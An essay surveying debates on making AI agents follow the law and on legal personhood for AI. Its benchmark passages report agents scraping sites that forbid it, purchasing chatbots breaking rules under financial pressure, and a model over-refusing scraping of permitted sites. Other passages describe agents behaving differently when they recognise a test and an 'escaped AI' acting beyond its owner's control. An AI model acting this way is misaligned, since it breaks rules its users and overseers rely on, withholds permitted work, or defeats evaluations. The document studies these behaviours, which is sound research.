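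**Unclear law.** An agent will eventually face a question that no statute or case clearly answers. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may act on a conclusion that no judge would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. American federal judges already make such a prediction, called an "Erie guess", when they have to apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled. The prediction must leave out improper influences on the court. A judge may not guess that a state court will rule a certain way because one of its members takes bribes, and an agent may not count on its own ability to bribe or deceive the court.

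Holmes's bad man also predicts how courts will rule, but he does so to learn whether they will penalise him, while the agent does so to determine what the law is. Predicting rulings doesn't work for rules that never reach a court, including many that bind only the executive branch. It could also concentrate power, because a single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

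Kolt and colleagues would rather have the AI reason as a lawyer does. In their example, an AI has been told only to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. The AI would look at how people resolved similar cases and consider the purpose of the instruction. People can check its reasons, though competent lawyers can apply these methods to the same text and disagree.

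O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, making them "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They write that an ordinary knife cannot be at fault for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge the ugly precedent of enslaved people, who had legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) offers a less disturbing comparison with Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, which the law recognises without making them legal persons.

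Kolt and colleagues' proposal requires no such change. A developer can train an AI to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, even if those rules don't legally apply to the AI. This seems enough to change the AI's behavior, since a legal duty that nobody can enforce against the AI adds nothing to its training. Imposing a duty on the AI would mainly help people deal with one another. For instance, a court could let a customer cancel a contract that an AI agent had obtained unlawfully, or hold a company liable for releasing an agent that ignores its duties.

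### Reasonable persons and guilty minds

Many laws refer to human abilities or states of mind, so someone has to translate them into terms that apply to an AI before it can follow them or a court can judge whether it did.

In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. Suppose an AI agent schedules lift repairs, and a lift falls because the agent missed a warning in 40,000 pages of sensor logs. The agent was careful enough by the standard of a human engineer, who could not have read the logs in time, but negligent by the standard of other AI agents, which would have found the warning in seconds. The human standard therefore excuses AI agents for failures they could easily have avoided. But if courts compare agents with each other instead, the standard rises with every new model, and an agent that was careful in March might be negligent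 in September without having changed.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a test for AI crimes that would also fit this case. A court would ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. The test gives a sensible answer for the lift, since anyone able to read 40,000 pages would have seen the warning. But if the agent were superhuman, jurors would have to imagine a reasonable person far more intelligent than themselves, and would probably need another AI to tell them what that person would have noticed.

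Most serious crimes also require a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, it is an offence to make a false written statement in order to obtain property, if the writer knows that it is false or recklessly ignores the risk. Suppose that an AI sales agent writes to a buyer that a used van has never been in an accident, and it has. O'Keefe and colleagues list evidence from which a court might infer what the agent "knew" and "intended":

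- the information it received, such as an accident report in the van's file
- its instructions from the developer and the seller
- the reasoning it wrote out before replying
- scientific study of its internal workings, a field called interpretability

Courts already deal with similar problems, since they can't read human minds and they attribute knowledge and intent to companies. A model's written reasoning is the most tempting evidence but perhaps the least reliable, because researchers have found that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

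The alternative is to forbid the conduct without requiring a guilty mind, so that nobody would have to prove what the agent believed or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest marking such offences with an asterisk. The sales agent would commit "deceptive business practice*" if it made the false statement and a reasonable person with the same file and the same abilities would have expected it to harm the buyer. Kolt and colleagues propose that AI should follow the rules that would apply if it were human, and they find some support in the wording of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

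This second wording still depends on a guilty mind. A human seller who honestly believes that the van is undamaged commits no offence, so to decide whether the agent's statement would be a crime "if" a human had made it, somebody must first decide what that imaginary human knew. The asterisk avoids this problem, because a court would need to establish only what information and abilities the agent had. However, the offence then covers careless mistakes as well as lies. If the accident report was in the file, the agent would be guilty even if it had overlooked the report. That hardly matters if the purpose is to train the agent, since an agent that avoids all false statements in sales does nobody an injustice, but it matters more if a company has to pay a fine for every such mistake.

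The as-if-human rule is a workable training target for ordinary conduct, but some crimes consist largely of a plan. A person who buys fertiliser and a timer may be a gardener or may be preparing a bomb, and a law that ignored intent would have to forbid the purchase in both cases or allow it in both. For attempts and conspiracies, courts and developers will therefore have to infer something like intent in machines, even if philosophers are uneasy about the word.

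### What developers ask for and what agents do

Two leading developers already mention the law in the documents that set out how their models should behave, but in different ways. OpenAI's Model Spec flatly requires models to "comply with applicable laws", which means they must not produce illegal content or take illegal actions. The word "applicable" leaves open which country's laws count. The Spec also ranks its rules in a "chain of command", so a user cannot simply waive this requirement.

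Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude instructed the model to prefer responses least associated with illegal or fraudulent activity, and borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues point out that the revised constitution of January 2026 no longer incorporates these texts. It treats the rule of law as one of many values for Claude to weigh, and calls for something like a professional's conscience as a backstop where the law permits something terrible. Anthropic's text is therefore further than OpenAI's from law-following AI and closer to the value-based approach that O'Keefe and colleagues consider less legitimate.

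A document shows only what a developer wants. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested what agents do by telling six models to scrape, or automatically copy, the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 forbade scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors where they may go. An agent broke the rules if it used its page-fetching tool to get any content from one of these 1,626 sites. The researchers repeated the test with eight versions of the instruction. The table shows how often the agents obeyed these sites' rules under three of them.

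| Model | Bare instruction to scrape | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

When told to "ignore the terms," Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that forbade scraping, but it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the 269 sites that did not. The instruction apparently made it refuse without checking what the terms were, so the 99.7% does not show a commitment to obeying the law.

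The results also bear on Hart and Holmes. When the researchers pasted in the rules without any warning, Claude complied 83.6% of the time, so the legal threat added little. GPT-5.2 complied less often with the warning (60.6%) than without it (73.9%), while the warning raised Gemini's compliance from 75.2% to 85.7%. For these models, supplying the rule mattered more than adding a threat. But they rarely looked for the rule unprompted, and even agents that checked a site's terms often went on to scrape it.

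Fetching one landing page is a trivial breach, and developers have since released stronger models. The researchers also tested 180 people, who complied about as often as the agents but wrongly refused much more often. AI agents may therefore be no more lawless than people, at least about website terms. But an agent can copy millions of pages in an afternoon, far more than a person can.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied twelve models as purchasing chatbots for companies, where the stakes were closer to corporate wrongdoing. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of how peers had fared each produced large failures to comply. Putting the rule in the chatbot's standing instructions did not reliably prevent these failures. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which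 ones would fail.

Okamoto and colleagues also found that stating the penalty for a breach could make the breach more likely. A chatbot told only that a purchase is illegal may refuse to make it. If it is also told that the fine is $10,000 and the saving is $50,000, it can calculate that the purchase is worthwhile despite the fine. A penalty that is too small can therefore turn an agent that would have obeyed into Holmes's bad man, which is a good argument for training agents to obey the law regardless of the penalty.

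Other tests have had similar results. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents acted legally when given harmless-sounding requests in six areas of European Union law. Larger models did not obey the law more often, and supplying the text of the regulation helped but did not guarantee compliance. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to prioritize the task over the legal limits on it.

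All this evidence is limited because AI systems sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and an agent that does so may obey the law in the test and break it elsewhere. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones. Even a bad result might mislead, if the agent broke a rule because it judged that nothing real was at stake. Kolt and colleagues also warn that training a model to score well on such tests may teach it to break the law in ways the tests miss.

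Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can build lasting obedience into AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods offer no strong guarantee of it. Kolt and colleagues are more hopeful, even about superintelligence. They argue that law has adapted to govern multinational companies and large bureaucracies, and that more capable AI should understand the law better and could help to enforce it. They admit that these are hopes. A better understanding of the law would also be as useful to an AI willing to break it for its user as to one that wanted to obey.

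### Loopholes, bad laws and large numbers

If training did make a superhuman AI reliably obey the law, Schneier's agent, which is instructed to maximise profit legally, would be a law-following AI of a sort. It would still search for every gap between what legislators wrote and what they meant.

Kolt and colleagues reply that the AI should obey the spirit of the law as well as the letter. Lawyers already work under rules of this kind, such as the ban on frivolous claims. Kolt and colleagues think the internal point of view could help, because someone who accepts a rule as a standard has less reason to look for ways around it. AI could also search for loopholes on the legislature's behalf, so that lawmakers could close them first. Kolt and colleagues add that lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients every day. That is less reassuring than they suggest, because human lawyers are slow and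 expensive, and legislatures have had time to respond to them. A law's supporters also often disagreed about its spirit when they voted for it.

An AI built to obey the law might have to obey unjust laws. For example, a government might legally order its police AI to compile a list of an ethnic minority's addresses. Kolt and colleagues say that a properly aligned AI would clearly refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a tax law that burdens a small group with no political power. An AI that chose which laws to follow would erode the rule of law, but one that always obeyed would remove a safeguard that has mattered in the past. They suggest that AI follow international human rights law where national law violates it.

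This helps, but it requires developers to decide which rights prevail and when. Relying on law was attractive because it spared them such choices. The argument about dictators also needs qualifying. A law-following AI would refuse to help with an illegal coup, but a leader who first took control of the legislature could change the law and then give the same orders.

**Conflicting laws.** An agent might have a developer in California, servers in Ireland, a user in Singapore and an effect on somebody in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list all these places as possible sources of the law it should follow, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. If server location decided the matter, a user could escape an inconvenient law by renting servers elsewhere. Lawyers have established rules for deciding which country's law governs a dispute, and an agent could apply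 them using location data and an up-to-date legal database. These rules will not help if one country orders a company to hand over its customers' records and another forbids it. Anything the agent does then is illegal somewhere, so its designers must tell it whether to refuse, ask a human or rank the two laws.

AI agents that each obey the law can still cause harm together, because existing law assumes that people act at human speed and in human numbers. Suppose ten million people each have an AI agent to look after their savings, and the agents all notice the same worrying sentence in a bank's accounts. Each agent moves its user's money within a second, and the bank collapses before its directors know what is happening. No agent broke the law, and each may have served its user well.

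Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that legislators did not write today's laws for the small decisions of billions of agents. They reply first that making agents comply with laws designed for humans could slow the agents down and give people time to intervene. That would work where the law already requires a signature, a waiting period or a human decision, but it would not save the bank, because no law required the agents to wait. Their second reply is to amend the law. Legislators would have to pass a limit on automated withdrawals before any agent could obey it, and they may not think of one until the first bank has failed.

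## Legal personhood: what it is and what could ground it for AI

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. Whether that would make the agents legal persons depends on the definition of a legal person, which lawyers dispute. Most start from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person, in the technical sense, is "a subject of legal rights and duties". Gray thought it a fiction to apply the word to anything without intelligence and will, but lawyers have done so for centuries. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, notes that Roman temples had rights, that admiralty courts could find a ship "guilty", and that an appeal court once appointed a lawyer for an Indian family's idol in a dispute over its custody.

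### One status or a bundle

Many lawyers treat personhood as a single status that an entity either has or lacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) takes this view but adds that the rights and obligations attached to the status vary widely. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature but imposes no obligations on it. Companies can own property, sue, borrow and commit crimes, but in the United States they have no right against self-incrimination.

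The Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki thinks the usual definition is too broad. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019), he imagines that people come to believe household robots feel pain and a legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots' welfare matters for its own sake, they now have a legal right and are therefore legal persons by the usual definition, although their owners can still sell them or switch them off. Animals have rights of this kind today and enslaved people once did, yet lawyers classify neither group as legal persons.

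Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats personhood as a cluster of "incidents". Passive incidents, such as protection from violence and from being owned, require no ability to act. Active incidents include liability for wrongs and the power to make contracts. An entity can have some incidents without others, and it counts as a person if it has enough of them. The two views disagree most about rivers and AI.

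| Entity | Person means anything with a legal right or duty | Kurki's Bundle Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | A person, because she can inherit property | A passive person, with protections but no power to make contracts |
| Company with many shareholders | A person, because it can sue and owe money | An active person, whose claims rest on its members' shared project |
| River that a statute calls a person | A person, because the statute gives it rights | Not a person, whatever the statute says |
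| AI agent that trades for a bank | Not a person, but would become one with its first right or duty | A tool, which legislators could move towards personhood one incident at a time |

Kurki excludes the Whanganui River because he thinks a duty can normally be owed only to something of "ultimate value", meaning something that matters for its own sake. Few lawyers in New Zealand would accept this, since an Act of their parliament declares the river a legal person. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1926 that "person" means whatever the law makes it mean, and he seems right. But the Bundle Theory is more useful for AI than Dewey's definition, because under it legislators must specify which rights and duties they have in mind. O'Keefe's agents, for example, would have what Kurki calls purely "onerous" personhood, which consists of duties alone.

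Kurki asks whether an AI in business has money separate from its owner's and whether anyone can overrule its decisions. A teenager's savings are separate from her father's, so his creditors cannot take them, but he may still control how she spends them. A bank's trading agent has neither separate money nor independence, since it trades with the bank's funds and the bank must honour every trade. In ancient Rome, a master could let a slave run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, which the master could take back at any time. Kurki thinks an AI with such a revocable fund would be an extension of its owner's legal personhood, not a legal person itself.

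### Moral status, citizenship and human rights

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Solum points out that legal personhood neither requires moral status nor follows from it. American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, but it doesn't follow that they have a moral one. In Kurki's example, a foundation exists to preserve an old manuscript, and an AI does all its work. Anyone who owes the foundation money owes it to the AI as administrator, even if the AI has no interests of its own. If the foundation installs a newer model after five years, the old one loses its claims, much as a retired mayor loses the powers of the office.

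Citizenship is membership of a particular state, and legal personhood does not require it. A tourist, for example, is a legal person in a country where she is not a citizen. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. Chesterman calls this a gimmick, since Sophia is essentially a chatbot with a face.

Human rights are rights that people have because they are human, and governments are supposed to respect them whether or not they want to. Most of these rights, such as the right not to be tortured, make no sense for a company, although the European Convention on Human Rights does protect companies' property. So "personhood for AI" may mean the right to hold a bank account, the right to vote or protection from deletion, and an argument for one may not support the others.

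### Useful or owed

Chesterman divides the reasons for granting personhood into instrumental ones, based on the usefulness of personhood, and inherent ones, based on what the entity deserves. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces this distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who is traditionally credited with explaining around 1250 that a monastery could hold rights as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. Because a monastery had no soul, its rights differed in kind from those of a human being.

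The instrumental reasons for making AI a legal person are mostly to provide someone to sue when it causes harm, or someone to own what it invents. Proposals for company-like forms for AI, including the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017, rest on instrumental reasons, as do proposals to give AI rights for the sake of human safety. How useful personhood would be depends on the alternatives. If an AI agent's owner had died or vanished, for example, a legislature could make the agent a person so that its victims had someone to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead describes a registration system that would refuse to register an agent without a clear owner, and would let an abandoned agent's credentials expire so that every system it contacted would reject it. The paper leaves open whether the law should recognise such an agent as a person.

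A legislature can withdraw personhood granted for instrumental reasons once it stops being useful. Withdrawing personhood that it owed to the AI would be wrong, so the inherent case for personhood has higher stakes.

### Solum's AI trustee

Solum wanted a more practical way to debate whether machines can think, so his article asks what difference the answer would make in court. His first thought experiment concerns a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. At first a program makes the investments and pays the beneficiaries, while a human trustee has the final say. Later the program invests better than people do, and one human nominally runs tens of thousands of trusts, mostly by signing papers. Eventually somebody setting up a trust leaves the human out, to save the fee or because human trustees occasionally embezzle.

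One objection is that a program cannot take responsibility as a trustee, because it has no money to compensate beneficiaries and nobody can jail it. Solum answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing such as theft. But if punishment is meant to deter theft, he says, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring, and beneficiaries should prefer it. If punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public a lesson, punishing a program seems pointless. Solum leaves this difficulty unresolved and notes that punishing companies raises it too.

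His answer about theft is much less convincing now. He imagined a program that could do only what the trust required, though he admitted in a footnote that a smarter one might break the law on its own initiative. The purchasing chatbots that Okamoto and colleagues tested broke rules under financial pressure, so a modern AI trustee would need to be deterred from doing the same, or at least monitored.

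The other objection is that a program can follow rules but cannot exercise judgment. Solum considers three situations that require it:

- *Changed circumstances.* A trust requires investment in Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. Solum pictured the program happily buying more at bargain prices.
- *Moral choices.* One beneficiary receives income for life and another gets the capital afterwards. If the first suddenly needs more money, the trustee has to decide what is fair to both.
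- *Lawsuits.* The trustee must decide whether to settle a claim and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money.

Solum replies that careful drafting could avoid many of these problems and that a human could take over during a lawsuit. Human trustees also make bad decisions, especially about litigation. But the law has no separate license for running only simple trusts, so at least some AI systems would have to be competent to run any kind of trust before the law would let AI serve as a trustee. In 1992, he thought this was a long way off. Today's language models can easily work out how a revolution would affect government bonds, so the question now is how reliably they would act on that knowledge.

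None of this depends on whether the program is conscious, since what matters to the beneficiary is that the payments are correct.

### Solum's AI that claims constitutional rights

In the second thought experiment, an AI claims rights under the United States Constitution for its own sake. It might argue, for instance, that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone from owning it.

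The simplest objection to legal personhood for an AI is that it is not human. Solum replies that people treat "human" and "person" as the same because humans are the only persons they have met. Someone who wants to exclude an AI with all the relevant human qualities needs to explain why biology should matter by itself. Humans might still refuse to grant AIs personhood out of self-interest, but slaveholders could have given the same reason for denying it to the people they enslaved.

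A more serious objection is that the AI lacks something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings, free will or a real understanding of what it says. The philosopher John Searle defended the point about understanding by imagining a man who knows no Chinese locked in a room. He answers Chinese messages by looking up the symbols in a rule book, and people outside believe he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Solum replies that people cannot look into one another's minds either. They infer what others think and feel from behavior, and a court would have to judge an AI the same way.

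Opponents might also say that people own what they make. But parents do not own the children they make, so this objection works only if the AI is not a person, which is what the court has to decide.

Solum concluded in 1992 that if an AI consistently behaved like a person, and science showed that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those in human minds, there would be very good reason to treat it as a person. AI has since come much closer to meeting the first condition, but it has done so by learning from enormous amounts of human writing. A chatbot that describes loneliness convincingly may therefore only have learned how lonely people write.

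### The inherent case, premise by premise

Solum's second thought experiment contains the argument that defenders of AI personhood still use:

1. Some capacity, such as consciousness, is enough to make a being a person whom the law ought to recognise.
2. Some AI system has, or will have, that capacity.
3. A court or another public body can verify this.
4. So the law ought to recognise that system as a person.

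An AI that met the first two premises would have a moral claim even if nobody could verify that it did. The argument includes the third premise because a judge cannot act on a fact that no one can establish.

**Which capacity?** Some people reject the first premise. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. This approach protects infants and excludes chatbots without any test, but it will not persuade citizens who do not share those beliefs. Ehrett still expects AI personhood to gain some political recognition eventually, because lawyers argue by analogy and companies already have many of these rights.

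American judges have considered whether legal personhood requires the capacity to bear duties. In *Lavery* (2014), the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a New York court to free a captive chimpanzee named Tommy through habeas corpus, a remedy for unlawful detention. The court refused, reasoning that legal rights come with duties, which a chimpanzee cannot bear. Chesterman reports that critics replied that infants and people in comas are persons even though they have no duties. The court had tried to address this point by saying that human beings can bear duties collectively. On that reasoning, an infant is a person because of her species rather than her own capacities. When the case reached the state's highest court in 2018, Judge Eugene Fahey agreed that the court should not hear the appeal but repeated the criticism about infants.

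The reasoning in *Lavery* would favour AI over chimpanzees, because an AI agent can read a statute and often follow it, and the chimpanzee in that case could not. If the capacity to bear duties were enough for personhood, a reliable tax program with no inner life would have a better claim to it than any animal. That capacity is a sensible requirement for signing contracts, but it does not explain why anyone would owe the program protection.

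Consciousness explains this better. Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, call an entity conscious if there is something it is like to be that entity. They argue that natural personhood requires consciousness that is unified, lasts over time and has high "valence", meaning that its experiences can be very good or very bad. Humans qualify because each is a lasting subject who can be happy or suffer.

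These extra conditions distinguish persons from other beings with moral status. Many philosophers think that some kind of consciousness is enough for moral rights, according to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. Consciousness would presumably give a mouse some moral status without making it a person. But the requirement that consciousness last is questionable. A man with amnesia so severe that he forgets each conversation within minutes is still a person, and nobody thinks his pain matters less because he will not remember it.

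**Is any AI conscious?** Hoel and Aguirre think the architecture of current AI makes consciousness unlikely, though they do not rule it out. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) describes how little evidence there is either way. Researchers have proposed hundreds of theories of consciousness and agree on none. When researchers combined several theories to estimate the probability that an AI is conscious, the estimate could range from 1% to 80% depending on their assumptions. Other researchers reported signs that models can observe their own internal states, or that they seek relief from something like pain, but critics found flaws in the experiments.

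An AI's own statements are poor evidence of feeling too. Neil Richards and William Smart coined the term "android fallacy", which Chesterman uses for the mistake of treating a machine as a moral agent because it behaves socially. In the 1960s, a program called Eliza mostly turned users' sentences into questions, yet some users insisted that it understood them even after being told how it worked. Chesterman compares granting personhood on this basis to giving a parrot legal standing for its eloquence. The fallacy is a reason to distrust inferences from behaviour to feeling, but it does not show that the feeling is absent, and it leaves open Solum's question of what else a court could rely on.

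The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel believes this uncertainty creates a dilemma. *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) considers systems that might be moral persons but might also fall far short of personhood. Giving them full rights could mean sacrificing real human interests for things that have no interests, but refusing could mean committing terrible wrongs. In 2026 Schwitzgebel circulated a draft of *Humanlike*, a book defending AI rights.

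One option is to avoid building AI that might be conscious. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called for a moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. Hoel proposes building "qualiaphobic" AI, designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to it. He models it on a lookup table, which finds each input in a list and returns the stored answer, with almost no internal activity that could count as conscious under a theory. If this worked, lawmakers could deny AI personhood without fear of wronging it. Hoel has not shown that engineers could make a capable system this way, and his proposal would not settle the status of the systems people already use.

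The law grants humans personhood without checking whether they are conscious. A newborn becomes a natural person by being born alive, which is easy to prove and hard to fake. Courts have no comparable marker for AI, and developers can train a model to claim or deny that it has feelings. A company that sells AI companions might prefer a model that claims to have feelings, while one that wants to delete old models freely might prefer a model that denies it.

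Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that tests alone can never settle whether an AI is conscious, because somebody must still decide whether what a test measures amounts to consciousness. This is a strong objection to leaving the decision to scientists, but a weaker one to letting law decide. Courts rule on intention and sanity without measuring them directly, and many legislatures have defined death by the loss of brain function although philosophers still argue about it. A legislature could choose a criterion for AI and accept some mistakes, but those mistakes might be large. In a civil case, a judge typically has to find a fact more likely than not. Because estimates of the probability of AI consciousness range from 1% to 80%, the ruling would depend on which expert's assumptions the judge adopted.

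### Copies and swarms

A judge who was certain that an AI was conscious would still have to decide how many persons were in front of her. The 30,000 or so agents working inside Anthropic might be one person, because they run on the same model or a few models, or they might be 30,000. Hoel notes that companies have proposed that each context window, the text a model works with in a single session, might be a separate being whose welfare matters. If each were a person, closing a chat might kill someone. If the model were the person, it would be holding thousands of conversations at once, most of them with no access to the others, which hardly fits the unified experience that Hoel and Aguirre require. They argue that the problem gets worse as developers build AI to work in swarms, because a swarm may have no single subject that could hold a right.

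Belrose (2026) argues in *AIs are not people* that AI can never be conscious, because people can copy, reset and replay software endlessly, while every organism lives through its experiences once. The conclusion does not follow, since a human patient would still feel pain even if surgeons could copy the patient's brain. Copying does make persons hard to count, which is a legal problem even if it doesn't settle whether they are conscious.

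Suppose an AI that is a legal person borrows $10,000 and then copies itself. Both copies remember signing the loan. A court could make each liable for the whole debt, as courts often do with business partners. Rights that the law gives equally to every person would be harder to handle. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel warns that if AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters, and elections would go to whoever could afford the most chips.

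This is a decisive argument against giving easily copied AI a vote, but not against every right. People can already create almost any number of companies, which does little direct harm to elections because companies cannot vote. Under Kurki's theory, a legislature could protect AI from cruelty and still deny it a vote. Hoel replies that the rights would not stay separate, because AI systems, unlike rivers, can argue for more of them. The history of companies gives this political prediction some support, since they have gained many person-like rights over the centuries.

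### Does more intelligence bring more status?

Greater intelligence does not give a person greater legal status. A physicist has one vote, like other voters, and killing a person with a severe intellectual disability is as much murder as killing the physicist. The law does require some ability for particular powers, which is why a six-year-old cannot sell a house. A superintelligence would presumably pass any such test, so it would have a strong claim to be competent as a trustee. Its intelligence would not strengthen its claim to protection unless it could also be harmed.

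John Rawls's account of equality suggests that a superintelligence would not gain authority over adults by understanding more than they do, even if adults have authority over children for that reason. Rawls compared the capacity for morality to being inside a circle, where points near the centre are no more inside than points near the edge. Similarly, once people understand enough to run their own lives, a cleverer neighbour does not acquire the right to do it for them. Humans also have a selfish reason to defend this principle, because if status rose with intelligence, they would rank below any superintelligence. Chesterman remarks that the question might then be whether AI recognises humans.

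The harder challenge is that a superhuman AI might feel more intensely than people do, or run as billions of contented copies. It could then resemble Robert Nozick's imagined "utility monster", which gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would have to give it everything. Hoel worries that an AI that believed it was such a monster could conclude that killing all humans was morally right, and that it would be acting on the ethics its makers had taught it. But this is an objection to adding up welfare without limit. Equal rights prevent that, because enjoying life more does not give a person a claim to somebody else's organs.

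### Chesterman's four options

Chesterman describes four ways governments could respond to the prospect of superintelligent AI. They could legislate that only humans and their collective institutions can be legal persons, which would stop judges from gradually extending the category. Some American states have already passed laws against AI personhood. Governments could also make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines. He calls this "neo-Butlerian", after a revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Prosecutors could probably prove that a program copies itself, but they couldn't prove that it is self-aware because nobody has a test for self-awareness.

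A third possibility is to let AI act for humans in limited fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name. This is closest to current law, since American statutes already let software make contracts for its users. Finally, an international charter could coordinate the rules, so that no country unsettles the law elsewhere by granting or refusing recognition on its own. These options are compatible, and a country could adopt the first and third together.

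Chesterman concludes that most states could make AI a legal person, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He fears that developers would use artificial persons to escape blame. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) similarly warns that talk of robot rights could shield the companies behind today's harmful AI. Chesterman also sees no evidence that any AI is conscious. He would reconsider legal personhood if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

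Chesterman's case against instrumental personhood is strong as long as almost every AI has an identifiable company behind it. His case against inherent personhood is less convincing. He asks an AI for empathy and accountability, which the law does not ask of infants, and he treats the lack of evidence as a reason to refuse personhood even though nobody knows what good evidence would look like. There is still a practical reason to wait, because a mistaken grant might be very hard to take back. Chesterman observes that the circle of legal persons rarely shrinks. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that recognition would not leave people defenceless, because the law could still allow a reversible shutdown. Waiting is also risky, because if some AI systems can already suffer, recognising their successors later would not help the current ones.

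## AI as a company-like legal person

Chesterman's fear that developers would use artificial persons to escape blame applies most directly to proposals that treat an AI system like a small company. Supporters of these proposals do not need to show that any AI is conscious, since companies are not conscious either.

### The responsibility gap

The usual argument starts from a "responsibility gap", which is a harm that an autonomous system causes and for which a court cannot fairly hold any human or company liable. It runs as follows:

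1. AI systems will cause some harms that their developers could not have foreseen and their users could not have prevented.
2. It would be unfair to hold the developers or users liable for those harms.
3. The victims should still be able to get compensation from somebody.
4. A legal person can own money, and a court can order it to pay.
5. So legislators should make such AI systems legal persons.

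In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because of something its software learned. The manufacturer did not program what the software learned, and the person in the car was not in control. He also cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes.

These examples don't establish the second premise. It seems fair to hold a manufacturer that profits from a million cars strictly liable for the crashes they cause. The flash crash involved human wrongdoing. A British trader later pleaded guilty in an American court to market manipulation, and prosecutors said his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

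Brensing's better cases come from *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which treats personhood as a flexible bundle of obligations that a society can confer to solve practical problems. An "escaped AI" acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan AI" no longer has an owner to sue. Personhood would let the victim sue the AI itself, but the victim would get no compensation if the AI had no money.

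An older argument for company-like AI has almost the opposite aim, which is to limit developers' liability. American companies that sell a defective product are generally liable for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, worried that this would lead developers to restrict how much an AI system could learn after they had sold it. Investors once similarly avoided businesses they could not closely control, because they were liable for all the debts, until company law limited their liability to what they had invested. Scherer thought that AI might eventually justify the same arrangement.

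One argument for making an AI a legal person is that victims would have somebody to sue, and the other is that its makers would pay less. A single statute could do both only if the AI had enough money to pay what its makers no longer would.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider how to compensate people for damage caused by robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a registration number for each robot. The last option was a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused.

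The resolution was only a request, and the Commission never proposed such a status. Brensing, drawing on a 2020 study by Andrea Bertolini, gives four reasons for the failure. The proposal had no clear test for which robots would qualify, few safeguards against manufacturers using the robots to avoid liability, and little detail about how the status would work. Industry also opposed it because of the legal uncertainty. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

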